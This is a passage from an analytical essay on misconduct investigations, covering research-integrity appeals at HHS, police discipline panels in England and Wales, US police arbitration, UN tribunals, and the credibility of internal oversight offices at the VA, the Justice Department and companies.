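In the 1990s the federal government ran some investigations itself, and appeal panels overturned the findings in two of the most prominent. The first concerned Mikulas Popovic, a researcher in Robert Gallo's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute and the lead author of a 1984 paper that helped establish that a retrovirus causes AIDS. A 1989 newspaper article alleged that the laboratory had misappropriated a virus sample from the Pasteur Institute in France. After a three-year investigation, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found in December 1992 that Popovic had falsified one sentence and seven data points. It called the misconduct "relatively minor" and proposed three years of close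 supervision.

Popovic appealed, and a panel of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board heard evidence for 12 days. In *Mikulas Popvic, M.D, DAB No. 1446* (1993), the panel concluded that ORI had not proved that anything in the paper was untrue, let alone that Popovic had meant to deceive anyone.

Six of the seven data points were table entries marked "ND", which a legend defined as "not done". Laboratory records indicated that those tests had been done, so ORI considered the entries false. But retrovirus specialists testified that Popovic had made a reasonable judgment about how to report the results, and that copying them exactly from the notebook would not have changed how they evaluated the experiment. The seventh data point was a reading of 10%. One of ORI's experts had inferred from a technician's notes that the true figure was probably 100%, but the technician's testimony showed that the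 expert had misunderstood her.

According to the panel, the investigators had settled on their reading of the disputed sentence while pursuing the separate dispute about the French virus. ORI's scientific advisers had got most of their information from those investigators, and none had experience isolating a new retrovirus. The hearing gave Popovic his first chance to cross-examine anyone.

The reversal of ORI's finding mainly exposed a poor investigation. The panel read the definition of misconduct as requiring an intent to deceive, which is hard to prove years later, but it said that it would have reached the same result without that requirement.

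The Imanishi-Kari case is harder to judge. Thereza Imanishi-Kari wrote a 1986 paper in the journal *Cell* with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. In 1991 NIH's fraud unit accused her of falsifying data and recommended a ten-year ban on research grants. MIT News reported that critics complained the unit operated as a "star chamber". In 1992 HHS replaced it with ORI and gave accused scientists a right of appeal. ORI reached the same conclusion as its predecessor. The Public Health Service's *ORI Finds Researcher Guilty of Misconduct* (1994) announced findings on 19 charges and cited forensic evidence and a statistical analysis of her data.

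A three-member panel cleared her of all 19 charges on 21 June 1996. Its members were two appeals board officials and an independent scientist, according to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996). The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* says she was cleared largely because the panel rejected testimony from the US Secret Service, which had examined the data she submitted in support of the paper.

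One reading is that the forensic evidence looked convincing in ORI's report but failed when Imanishi-Kari's lawyers could challenge it. Ehrlich was more critical in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, noting that two of the three panelists were department lawyers and that the panel could not deny that many things were wrong. The panel found only that ORI had not proved its charges by a preponderance of the evidence. It ruled ten years after the paper appeared, and such a delay makes it harder both to prove fabrication and to defend honest but untidy work.

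### What ORI did after the reversals

ORI dropped its charges against Gallo soon after it lost the Popovic case. BioWorld attributed the decision to that defeat and one other reversal, and quoted an observer who thought the events had crippled the office. This is the backward effect in the model, since ORI had learned that it was less likely to win than it had assumed. Gallo never had a hearing on the charges, so we can't tell whether the case against him was sound.

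ORI lost less often than the famous reversals suggest. In 1996, the year of the Imanishi-Kari decision, it closed 49 cases. Seventeen ended in findings of misconduct or administrative actions, and the panel overturned one, according to the *ORI Annual Report 1996*. Panels also ruled for the government. According to NIH, the panel upheld a three-year debarment for a researcher named Langlois, who had admitted spiking colleagues' reagents to make his results look reproducible. He contested only the length of the penalty, so his appeal did not test the quality of the investigation.

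Fresh hearings were also slow. The Office of Research Integrity's *Appeals to DAB* explains that the accused could request documents, call witnesses and cross-examine them, and that ORI depended heavily on the institutions involved for its own witnesses. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Kimon J. Angelides, Ph.D* (1999), Angelides appealed against 11 charges in April 1997, and the panel ruled 22 months later, in February 1999.

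The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1999* describes a redesign that separated investigators from decision-makers. Institutions would keep their role, while the department's inspector general would take over any federal investigations. ORI would review the evidence and recommend findings to the Assistant Secretary for Health, who would make the decision. The accused could still appeal to a panel. Investigators would therefore have to convince someone who had not worked on the investigation before a scientist received a federal finding. This check might have caught some of the errors in the Popovic case without a 12-day hearing.

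### The 2024 rule

The rule that institutions have had to follow since January 2026 gives them more time and gives accused scientists a narrower appeal. According to a summary by COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, the time limit rises from 60 to 90 days for an inquiry and from 120 to 180 days for an investigation, so the two together can take nine months instead of six. An institution that exceeds the inquiry limit must write down why, so the penalty for lateness is about as light as at the Pentagon.

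On appeal, an administrative law judge now reviews only the record. Neither side can demand documents from the other or insist on adding evidence. The judge asks whether ORI's findings are reasonable and free of any material error of law or fact. *The Administrative Law Judge's ruling* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the judge 60 days after the last submission to rule, though the judge can extend this limit.

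The ruling is only a recommendation to the Assistant Secretary for Health, who also oversees ORI. Judges also issued recommended decisions under the earlier rules, as in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Christian Kreipke, Ph.D., DAB CR5109* (2018).

HHS first proposed to let the judge hold a limited hearing when the parties genuinely disputed an important fact, and asked for comments on whether this was necessary. One commenter replied that the existing procedures were sufficient, and HHS removed the hearing from the final rule. There is a reasonable case for that view, since the accused can now read the full record, submit information, and meet ORI with a lawyer present before ORI makes a finding. Fresh hearings are also expensive, and a scientist who knows that a hearing is years away may use the threat of one to get a lenient settlement.

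But none of those steps lets the accused cross-examine a witness. The technician's testimony helped Popovic greatly, and under the new rule he could not have questioned her before the judge. A judge might also have found ORI's interpretation of "not done" reasonable, even though other interpretations were possible. However, the panel said the investigators had sometimes ignored or misrepresented evidence already in the record, and a careful judge could catch that from the file alone.

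Under the model, the change makes a finding easier to defend and more likely to be upheld, so we would expect faster cases, more findings and more undetected mistakes. The rule is too recent to test this with case statistics.

### Police misconduct panels in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a police officer has a "case to answer" if there is enough evidence for a panel to find misconduct. In serious cases, a three-member panel then hears the evidence, decides whether the allegation is more likely than not to be true, and sets any penalty. The panel makes the first formal finding rather than hearing an appeal, but investigators must persuade people who took no part in the investigation.

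Senior police officers used to chair these panels. The government opened the hearings to the public in 2015 and replaced the police chairs with independent lawyers in 2016, to promote transparency, independence and justice (Surrey PCC, *LQP Handbook*, 2024). In May 2024 it made police officers the chairs again, according to Serjeants' Inn (2024), a barristers' chambers.

| | Chair | Other members | Police members |
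|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Senior police officer | One police officer, one independent member | 2 of 3 |
| 2016 to May 2024 | Independent lawyer | One police officer, one independent member | 1 of 3 |
| Since May 2024 | Senior police officer | Two independent members | 1 of 3 |

A lawyer still advises the panel but no longer has a vote. The two independent members can outvote the police chair, so the panel has not simply returned to its old form.

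The Home Office (2023), the government department in charge of policing, argued in a review that chief constables could not reasonably be held accountable for standards in their forces while someone else decided whether an officer guilty of gross misconduct kept their job. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, predicted a return to "kangaroo courts" and told Personnel Today that legally qualified chairs had made decisions fairer and reduced appeals.

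The clearest evidence on having lawyers chair hearings comes from London's Metropolitan Police. Researchers compared hearings in the 22 months before and after a lawyer first chaired one. Panels chaired by senior officers dismissed 67 of 142 officers (47%), while panels chaired by lawyers dismissed 31 of 92 (34%). Lawyers' panels also found the case proven less often, in 70% of hearings compared with 87%. Assuming that panels dismissed only officers whose cases were proven, about two-thirds of the gap in dismissal rates came from lawyers' panels finding fewer cases proven, and the rest came from lighter penalties.

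The dismissal rate at fast-track hearings, which senior officers still ran, held steady at 92%. This suggests that a general shift towards leniency did not cause the drop, although the evidence in fast-track cases is so strong that their rate could hardly have changed much.

The lawyers may have stopped forces from dismissing officers on thin evidence, or they may have demanded more proof than the balance of probabilities requires. The results by ethnicity complicate the first explanation. The dismissal rate for white officers fell from 46% to 27%, while the rate for ethnic minority officers rose slightly, from 52% to 58%. If lawyers had simply been stricter about evidence, we would expect both rates to fall. But lawyers chaired just 19 hearings of minority officers in the sample, so two or three different decisions could have turned that rise into a fall. The comparison is also observational,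 and the cases may have changed.

National data did not settle the question because the Home Office could not tell from its records which hearings had a legal chair. Police Oracle, a trade publication, reported in *Evidence 'does not support' decline in dismissals since 2016* that the review's evidence did not support the idea that dismissals had fallen since lawyers took over as chairs.

The Home Office's *Police misconduct, England and Wales* (2026) covers cases that forces finalized in the year to March 2025, most of which came after police chairs returned. Panels at ordinary hearings dismissed 303 of 539 officers, or 56%, down from 64% a year earlier. They found gross misconduct in 69% of cases, down from 74%. Supporters of police chairs would have expected both rates to rise.

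Forces also sent 81% of allegations with a case to answer to formal proceedings that year, up from 71%, and the additional cases were probably weaker or less serious on average. The statistics don't separate panels by type of chair, and some of the hearings may have taken place under the old rules. A presumption that gross misconduct leads to dismissal came into force in May 2025, so a later rise in dismissals would not show that police chairs had caused it either.

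Cases with a misconduct proceeding took a median of 478 days from start to finish, compared with 140 days for those without one. Much of the gap must reflect how serious and complicated the cases were, because investigators send the worst ones to a hearing. *The Police (Conduct) (Amendment) Regulations Podcast* (2024), from Capsticks, a law firm that advises police forces, warned that the new panels could slow proceedings. The median for all cases rose from 187 to 210 days, but several forces attributed the increase to clearing old cases.

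Officers can appeal to the Police Appeals Tribunal if the decision was unreasonable, important new evidence emerges, or the procedure was unfair. That year's cases led to 55 appeals. The tribunal heard 28 and upheld six, and four of those officers got their jobs back. Fewer than 1% of hearings ended in a successful appeal. Either the panels made few serious errors, or the grounds for appeal are too narrow to cover them.

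Until recently, only the accused officer could appeal to this tribunal. A chief constable who thought a panel had been too lenient had to ask a court to overturn its decision, as the head of the British Transport Police did successfully. The government has since promised chief officers a right of appeal to the tribunal, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Police (Conduct, Performance and Complaints and Misconduct) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). When only the accused can appeal, appeals can correct only decisions that were too harsh, which pushes results towards leniency over time.

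Forces may also find ways to remove officers without a misconduct hearing. The 2023 review recommended that officers who cannot keep basic security clearance be liable to removal. Capsticks' *Latest changes to Police Conduct and Vetting Regulations come into effect* (2026) reports that new regulations added automatic bars to clearance in July 2026. If misconduct hearings are hard to win, managers have a reason to use the clearance process instead, and the officer leaves without a panel deciding whether the allegation was true.

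### Arbitration in US police discipline

Many US police officers can challenge a punishment before an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the police union usually helps choose. *Police Disciplinary Appeals* (Stephen Rushin, 2019) examined police union contracts from 656 departments. Most of the contracts let officers take a case to arbitration, and most of those gave the arbitrator broad power to decide the facts and the penalty again.

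In *Police Arbitration* (2021), Rushin collected 624 arbitration decisions from 2006 to 2020. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the punishment in 52% of them. They ordered the department to reinstate the officer in 46% of dismissal cases, and they shortened suspensions by about 49% on average.

Arbitrators most often said the penalty was too severe for the offence, or harsher than what other officers had received for similar conduct. They cited weak evidence or flawed procedure somewhat less often. Many reversals therefore did not contradict the investigators' account of what happened.

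Defenders of arbitration would say that it exposes arbitrary management. If a department suspends one officer for ten days for lying and dismisses another for the same lie, the second officer has a legitimate complaint. Critics would reply that requiring consistent penalties locks in past leniency, since a new chief who wants to take lying more seriously has to overcome every light penalty a predecessor imposed. Arbitrators also depend on both sides for future appointments, which may encourage them to compromise between the two. The 49% average doesn't prove this, because arbitrators would produce a similar average by cancelling half of all suspensions and leaving the rest unchanged.

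The 52% figure also overstates how much police discipline is reversed. Officers who accept their punishment never reach an arbitrator, and unions have limited money, so they probably back the cases they expect to win. In England and Wales, only 11% of appeals to the tribunal succeeded. But the tribunal has narrower grounds for intervening than arbitrators do, so the difference is weak evidence of which country's investigators do better work.

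A police chief who expects arbitration may set the original punishment lower or higher than they otherwise would. One who fears having to reinstate an officer may suspend the officer instead of firing them, while another may impose a 20-day suspension in the hope of ending up with ten. Rushin's sample contains only penalties that officers contested, so it can't show how common either practice is.

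### United Nations tribunals

Before 2009, UN staff accused of misconduct went before joint committees that could only advise the secretary-general. The General Assembly then created two courts that can overturn his decisions, the UN Dispute Tribunal and, above it, the UN Appeals Tribunal.

In *Molari* (2011), the Appeals Tribunal held that when a staff member could lose their job, the organization must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It defined this as evidence that makes the facts "highly probable". UN rules allow a lower standard, a preponderance of the evidence, for milder penalties such as a demotion.

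The two standards give managers a reason to base a penalty on the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the offence. If investigators think it 65% likely that a supervisor assaulted a colleague, the organization can demote the supervisor but not dismiss them. Demotion would leave a guilty supervisor working there or punish an innocent one. Dismissal would require more evidence, which takes time to find and may not exist if nobody else was present.

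The problem is harder when witnesses are afraid. In *Liyanarachchige* (2010), the Appeals Tribunal held that the organization cannot discipline someone on anonymous statements alone, so investigators need an identifiable witness or independent evidence. The rule protects staff from accusers they cannot question, but it also helps an offender whose victims have good reason to fear retaliation.

The General Assembly has since amended the Dispute Tribunal's statute to make disciplinary appeals more like a review of the record. The judges start from the file the organization compiled, but they may admit other evidence. They decide whether the evidence establishes the facts, whether the facts amount to misconduct, and whether the procedure was fair and the penalty proportionate.

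When the tribunal cancels a dismissal, it must also set a sum that the organization can pay instead of reinstating the staff member, normally no more than two years' net base salary. This lets the organization keep out someone it still believes is dangerous, but also someone its investigators wrongly accused.

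## Whether an office inside the institution can investigate it credibly

A dismissed police officer or UN official can ask a tribunal to overturn a harsh finding, but hardly anyone can appeal a finding that was too mild. If an internal office clears a manager who did take bribes, its report is usually final, and the public has to decide how far to trust the office.

Calling an office credible can mean that it usually reaches the right answer or that people outside the institution accept its answers. A careful office that keeps its files secret may be accurate and still not be believed.

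### The arguments for and against

Defenders of inside offices argue first that their investigators already know the institution. An investigator who has worked in a hospital system knows which records a ward keeps, who signs them and which excuses for gaps in them are plausible. An outsider has to learn this during the investigation, often from the people under suspicion. Inside investigators can also open files and order interviews on the day a complaint arrives, before anyone deletes messages. Some employees will talk more freely to a colleague who understands the job than to a prosecutor, particularly about mistakes.

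Critics reply that the same closeness makes investigators loyal to the people they investigate. Investigators may have trained with the accused or expect to work for them later, and managers control their promotions. A serious finding can also bring the institution lawsuits, fines and resignations, so even managers with nothing to hide may prefer a mild one. Employees may say less to an inside office if they think it will pass their names to a supervisor.

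An institution's interest in finding the truth depends on the case. A bank that suspects a cashier of stealing wants the truth as much as any outsider does. Its interests diverge from the public's when the accused runs the bank, or when customers could sue over what investigators find.

To see how leniency affects the credibility of an office's findings, suppose that 40% of accused executives are guilty. An accurate office wrongly clears 20% of the guilty, and a lenient office clears 70%. Both wrongly find against 5% of the innocent.

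| | Accurate office | Lenient office |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of guilt after a finding against the executive | 91% | 80% |
| Chance of guilt after a clearance | 12% | 33% |

A finding against an executive is fairly convincing from either office. Clearances are harder to interpret because outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of office issued them. If they think both kinds are equally likely, they should put the chance of guilt after a clearance at 24%, twice what it would be if they knew the office was accurate. An accurate office therefore has a practical reason to let outsiders check its work.

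### Police internal affairs and civilian bodies

Researchers have tried to test whether internal offices investigate credibly by comparing how often police internal affairs units and civilian bodies sustain complaints, with conflicting results. In a 2006 analysis of a national survey, Hickman found that police agencies in places with a civilian complaint review board sustained 6% of use-of-force complaints, compared with 11% elsewhere.

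In *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, Terrill and Ingram (2015) studied 5,563 investigated allegations from eight US cities, covering two years in each city between 2004 and 2008. The table groups their counts by how each city handled complaints.

| Who investigated | Cities | Allegations | Sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs only | Fort Wayne, Columbus | 1,967 | 11.8% |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% |
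| Internal affairs or commanders, with citizens reviewing outcomes | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 769 | 18.6% |
| Internal affairs or commanders, with a civilian office handling intake | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% |
| Internal affairs, with a civilian office investigating serious allegations | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% |

After adjusting for the share of force and discourtesy allegations, Terrill and Ingram found that the odds of a sustained finding were 78% higher with citizen review than with internal affairs alone. If internal affairs alone sustained 12% of allegations, that would mean about 19% with citizen review. St. Petersburg accounts for much of the unadjusted gap between cities with and without citizen review. It sustained 29% of its allegations, three-quarters of which fell into a miscellaneous category, including breaches of procedure, that most of the cities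 sustained more often than force complaints. Without St. Petersburg, the rate for the citizen-review cities drops to 13.5%. But Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg still sustained allegations more often than Columbus after the adjustment.

Terrill and Ingram also compared types of investigators. Officers' own commanders were the least likely to sustain an allegation, with odds 39% below those of internal affairs. This fits the loyalty argument, although commanders mostly handled minor matters. Civilian investigators did not differ significantly from internal affairs. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the margin of error for civilians runs from about half the odds of internal affairs to nearly 1.3 times them. The evidence is also limited because Albuquerque was the only one of the eight cities where a civilian office regularly investigated cases itself.

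#### Why the rates are hard to compare

Civilian bodies and internal affairs units often receive different complaints. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025) measures how hard it was to complain by the distance to the reporting center, where complainants had to sign an affidavit in person. Complaints about more distant incidents were more likely to be sustained, though the result was significant only for Black residential areas. Presumably people with weak evidence gave up more often when the journey was long. A civilian board that makes complaining easy would then sustain a smaller share of complaints, even if it uncovered more misconduct.

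The share of complaints sustained also depends on how they are counted. Terrill and Ingram counted each allegation against each officer separately, so if a man accuses two officers of both rudeness and excessive force, they count four allegations. If investigators sustain one, the rate is 25%, but a body that counts whole complaints would report 100%.

Official labels can also hide what people complained about. In an unfinished draft, *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) examined more than 25,000 allegations in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. In Philadelphia, 36% of the complaints labeled "departmental violations" in the public data concerned serious matters such as improper searches, improper arrests or theft.

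"Civilian oversight" also covers bodies with very different powers. Ba and colleagues found civilian bodies in 69 of the 100 largest US police jurisdictions. Of these, 46 could investigate independently, 42 could issue subpoenas and only five could impose discipline. Cities also tend to create such bodies after a scandal, so a low rate of sustained complaints may reflect a police force that resisted complaints before the body existed. Sustained rates vary just as widely where internal affairs units work without a civilian body. Terrill and Ingram cite reviews that found 2% of use-of-force complaints were sustained in Los Angeles and 11.6% in a survey of agencies in Washington State.

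None of these rates measures accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the allegations were true. Data are also scarce. Mikdash (2023) notes that full police disciplinary records are available in only 12 states, and even those usually omit allegations that investigators did not sustain.

#### Evidence from a causal design

*Strengthening police oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2025) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. In Chicago, civilian investigators received complaints almost at random. Some supervising investigators were more likely than others to obtain the sworn affidavits needed to pursue a complaint, so an officer's chance of facing a full investigation depended partly on luck. This lets researchers compare otherwise similar officers.

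Officers whose complaints went to the more persistent supervisors received fewer new complaints in the first three months of the investigation. Before a police scandal in the city, they also made more arrests, so they probably had not just withdrawn from contact with the public. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed.

The study shows that the person handling a complaint can change how an officer behaves. It does not show whether civilians investigate better than internal affairs, because all the supervisors were on the civilian side. *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, a quasi-experimental study, compares police agencies more broadly, but it measures arrests, crime and the use of deadly force, not the quality of investigations.

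#### Whether the public believes the findings

Ba and colleagues also surveyed residents of the three cities. People who saw overall statistics on sustained complaints and discipline trusted the police less. Detailed accounts of how investigators had handled particular complaints left a relatively better impression. If the result holds up in a finished version of the paper, an office could gain more trust by publishing its reasoning than its statistics. But a low rate of sustained complaints may be a fair reason for distrust, and a well-written account can make a poor investigation look thorough.

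### The accountability office at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has about 400,000 employees, has had an Office of Accountability and Whistleblower Protection since 2017. The office's head answers to the secretary. The office investigates misconduct by senior leaders and retaliation against whistleblowers, the cases in which a department's leaders have the most to lose.

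The VA inspector general's *Failures Implementing Aspects of the VA Accountability and Whistleblower Protection Act* (2019) describes serious faults in the office's first two years. In the most striking case, a whistleblower had a complaint pending against a senior leader who had social ties to the office's executive director. At the leader's request, the office investigated the whistleblower instead, and substantiated the allegations without interviewing that person.

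The office also put other whistleblowers at risk. In its first year it sent 2,526 submissions to other parts of the department without adequately protecting the complainants' identities. Some complaints could have reached the facility they were about. At least 51 of the submissions alleged retaliation by a supervisor, which the office should have investigated itself.

The office was often too harsh as well as too lenient. Its investigators looked for enough evidence to support an allegation and often did not try to find evidence against it. One disciplinary official described an investigation as "a [disciplinary] action in search of evidence". A finding from an inside office is therefore not always an admission against the institution's interest, since the institution's leaders may welcome a finding against a critic.

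The one-sided files may also have protected guilty executives. Federal News Network reported that the office handled 35 cases against VA leaders between June 2017 and March 2019, and that the officials who set penalties agreed with its recommendations in only three. By May 2019 the department had used its new powers to remove one senior executive. VA OIG attributed the lighter penalties partly to missing guidance on punishment and to files that left out evidence favorable to the accused, though leaders protecting one another could also explain those numbers.

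It is hard to say how much of this the reporting line caused. The investigation of the whistleblower resulted from a friendship between two senior people, and an office outside the department would have been less exposed to that friendship. But moving the office would not have fixed its interviews, because most of the investigators were human resources specialists with little investigative training and the office had no comprehensive written procedures.

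The inspector general is also inside the department, but is appointed by the president and reports to Congress as well. The VA case therefore compares two internal offices with different reporting lines. The stronger design does not guarantee good work. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight*, reports that some employees now accuse the VA inspector general of weakening the office's work, while it also has staffing problems.

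#### Later reforms and the outside alternative

A new head took over the accountability office in January 2019 and began to change it. The office later hired its own lawyers, after critics had worried about it getting advice from the department's general counsel, whose job is to protect the department. According to Federal News Network, the office's head told lawmakers that the general counsel does not review the office's investigations or disciplinary recommendations.

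Advocacy groups still wanted Congress to move retaliation cases to the Office of Special Counsel. They cited its independence, its decades of experience and its power to bring cases before the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to Government Executive's *Administration officials defend maligned whistleblower protection office, though lawmakers still want changes* (2023). Employees can already complain to either the Office of Special Counsel or the internal whistleblower protection office, so it should be possible to compare the two.

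GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) attempts to compare how quickly the Special Counsel, which is outside the VA, and the VA's own accountability office handle retaliation cases. The Special Counsel's median VA case took 61 days in fiscal 2020 and 77 in fiscal 2024, while the accountability office's median fell over the same period. Those medians include many cases that closed early. When the Special Counsel obtained a favorable outcome for the complainant, the median was 399 days, partly because its lawyers had to negotiate, mediate or litigate. The accountability office's shorter times could reflect efficiency or quicker dismissals.

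Data on outcomes would help settle this, but the department cannot consistently track how it remedied retaliation. For fiscal 2019 to 2023, the Special Counsel recorded 90 settlements of retaliation cases, while the accountability office recorded only 30 such settlements. The department also does not monitor whether managers carry out the settlements.

Employees seem willing to use the inside office, which received 577 retaliation cases in fiscal 2020 and 736 in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *VA Whistleblowers* (2023). Officials credit the office's improving reputation for a later rise in closed cases, but more retaliation would also produce more complaints.

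Employers can undo that willingness in other ways. At a 2026 Senate hearing, Angus King raised reports that the VA had made employees sign non-disclosure agreements that lacked the legally required exception for whistleblowers. Michael Tierney, the nominee to lead the office, replied that such agreements have no place in whistleblowing (Bar Harbor Story, *King Secures Confirmation that Whistleblowers Protections Remain Intact at the VA*).

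### Lawyers' misconduct at the Justice Department

At the Justice Department, the inspector general can investigate an FBI agent who lies to a court, but the case of a prosecutor who does the same normally goes to the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which works under the attorney general. OPR kept responsibility for investigating the department's lawyers when Congress created the inspector general's post in 1988.

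One reason for this arrangement is that judging a prosecutor takes legal expertise, since investigators have to decide whether an argument was improper or merely aggressive, and whether a disclosure rule was clear at the time. A single specialist office should also apply those rules consistently. And prosecutors need some freedom to make unpopular charging decisions without an investigator second-guessing each one.

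Horowitz told senators that there was no principled reason to treat lawyers differently from FBI agents. His office was the only federal inspector general's office without authority over its agency's lawyers. To answer the objection about expertise, he promised to assign only attorneys to these cases and to use OPR's existing standards.

Horowitz proposed keeping OPR but letting the inspector general see incoming allegations, choose which to investigate and leave the rest to OPR. This is already how it works with the internal affairs offices of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Horowitz said that discipline at both agencies had improved substantially since his office gained statutory authority over them in 2002, largely because of its oversight. He gave no figures to support this claim, which he made while asking for more power for his office.

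An association of federal prosecutors also wanted more independence, but it proposed making OPR itself independent, with a head nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Horowitz replied that Congress already had an independent office in the department and did not need a second. The prosecutors' proposal would keep the specialists together. Horowitz's would be cheaper, but the inspector general might take the famous cases and leave OPR with routine ones.

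Events since then have strengthened the case for change. Senior department leaders removed the head of OPR in 2025, CBS News reports, whereas only the president can dismiss the inspector general. The inspector general recently declined to investigate prosecutors who had falsely accused an Olympic athlete, David Hearn, of vandalizing the Reflecting Pool in Washington, because the matter belonged to OPR. If OPR clears the prosecutors, even after a sound investigation, outsiders will have reason to wonder whether its staff felt free to find against them.

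### What corporate hotline records show

Companies usually keep internal complaints private, but Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. The records covered how thoroughly managers reviewed each report, how long they took and what they concluded.

Stubben and Welch found signs that companies with many internal reports are well run. Companies with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or evidence of manipulated earnings were less likely to use their internal reporting systems actively, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. More reports also went with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to the summary of their research in U4's *Responses to common challenges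 encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*.

Internal offices may cause part of this by catching problems before regulators do. But a well-managed company would probably have both a busy hotline and few fines, whatever its investigators did. The study also cannot show whether managers reached the right conclusions. If a company wrongly dismissed a complaint about its chief executive, the complaint would be recorded as closed and unsubstantiated.

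The data came from a company that provides whistleblowing systems, so they cover only its customers. The company also benefits commercially from evidence that hotlines work, although that doesn't make the analysis wrong. The benchmarks that hotline vendors publish for closure times and substantiation rates share these problems. In addition, each customer decides what counts as closed or substantiated, and the figures combine complaints about rude managers with allegations of fraud. A compliance office that matches the median may still be slow or lenient with the few reports about its own executives.

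### Designs that mix inside and outside

An institution can keep investigators inside and give outsiders part of the work. The three common ways of doing so correct different errors.

| Design | What outsiders can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of an internal inquiry | Poor reasoning and visible gaps in the file | They cannot see evidence that nobody collected |
| Outside direction of internal staff | The choice of witnesses and questions | The staff return to their old managers afterwards |
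| Automatic transfer of senior cases | Leaders' influence over their own cases | Someone inside may decide that the rule does not apply |

In the citizen-review cities that Terrill and Ingram studied, outside reviewers looked only at final decisions or appeals and conducted no investigations. Their review may have raised the share of allegations sustained because investigators who expected a critical reader did more work. It may also have encouraged investigators to sustain doubtful allegations if they expected reviewers to question a dismissal. Research misconduct cases work similarly when a federal office reviews a university's investigation of its own scientist.

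Reviewing the office's investigations takes little work because nobody has to repeat the interviews, and the institution keeps its advantages of access and knowledge. However, reviewers will miss complaints that the office rejected at intake unless they can sample those too.

Under outside direction, an outsider decides what to investigate and how, and the institution's employees carry out the investigation. In England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct can direct investigations that a police force's own staff carry out. This gives outsiders influence while evidence is still fresh, but they have to rely on investigators who have other duties and other bosses. The inspectors general's Integrity Committee has a similar problem with its borrowed staff.

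Automatic transfer removes a case from the inside office once the case meets a set condition, such as the accused holding a certain rank. Albuquerque sent serious allegations, including those about the use of force, to its civilian office. The VA did nearly the reverse when it gave allegations against senior executives to an office under the secretary.

A rule for transferring cases to an outside investigator depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. VA employees must refer possible serious crimes to the inspector general, but the VA's accountability office investigated some possible felonies itself. A rule based on the accused person's rank is easier to apply than one based on the seriousness of the allegation, but it misses cases that begin with a junior employee and later lead to the executive who gave the orders. The Justice Department handles both problems better for FBI agents,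 because its inspector general sees the allegations against them and decides which ones to take.

### Which cases suit an inside office

Internal offices work best when the institution is the victim and the evidence is in its own records, as with theft, false expenses and most breaches of procedure by junior staff. In these cases its leaders want the truth, and an investigator who knows the payroll system will find it faster than an outsider could.

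The John Beale case at the Environmental Protection Agency, recounted in POGO's *Watching the Watchdogs*, shows both the strength of an internal investigator and a common failure. Beale, a senior adviser, collected pay and bonuses for years while claiming that he was absent on secret work for the CIA. The agency's inspector general noticed irregularities in his pay in 2010 and referred them to human resources, but nothing changed. The agency's lawyers learned of further concerns in November 2012 and took three months to tell the inspector general. Once the inspector general's office had the case, it exposed a fraud of nearly $1 million, and Beale pleaded guilty by September 2013. The agency had the records throughout, but nobody with the authority and will to pursue them had taken charge.

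Internal offices can also handle embarrassing cases if they are free to publish. The inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, revealed that a staff conference in Las Vegas had cost more than $800,000. Officials resigned or lost their jobs, and five months later the inspector general told Congress that employees were sending more tips.

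An inside office is much less suited to investigating allegations against the institution's leaders. According to POGO, the Pentagon inspector general's office wrote in a draft report that Leon Panetta, while director of the CIA, had disclosed top secret information at an event that a filmmaker attended. The acting inspector general released a version without this finding. By then Panetta had served as secretary of defense, and she was seeking the permanent inspector general post. POGO's account does not establish why she made the change, but someone with no job at stake would have been easier to believe.

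Retaliation complaints are similarly risky, because the accused supervisor often has friends among the people who will handle the case. Cases in which the institution's own policy may have caused the harm are risky too, because an inside office can blame an employee for breaking a rule more easily than it can blame the leaders who wrote a bad one. If one of these risky cases also depends on one person's word against another's, an outsider should conduct the interviews, because a reviewer will find little in the file to check.

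Some cases should go to an outside investigator even when inside investigators would reach the right conclusion. A chief executive who did nothing wrong needs to be cleared by someone people will believe, and they will rarely believe the company's own compliance office. Inside staff can still secure the records on the first day and explain them to the outside investigator, which preserves much of the speed of an internal investigation.

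## Separating the search for causes from the search for blame

A misconduct investigator asks whether someone broke a rule. After a plane crash or a fatal hospital error, it is often more important to learn the cause, because the same thing could happen again even if everyone follows the rules. A safety investigation examines why an accident or incident happened in order to prevent another one, and it does not assign blame.

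National guidance in England tells staff on mental health wards not to use risk assessment tools for self-harm. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, found that everyone was using them. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said staff gave two reasons. They could not get past the first screen of the computer system until they had ticked a risk assessment box, and they were afraid that a coroner would ask about the tools after a death. A misconduct investigator could have found all of them in breach of the guidance without changing the computer system. Staff who expected such a finding would also have had good reason to deny using the tools.

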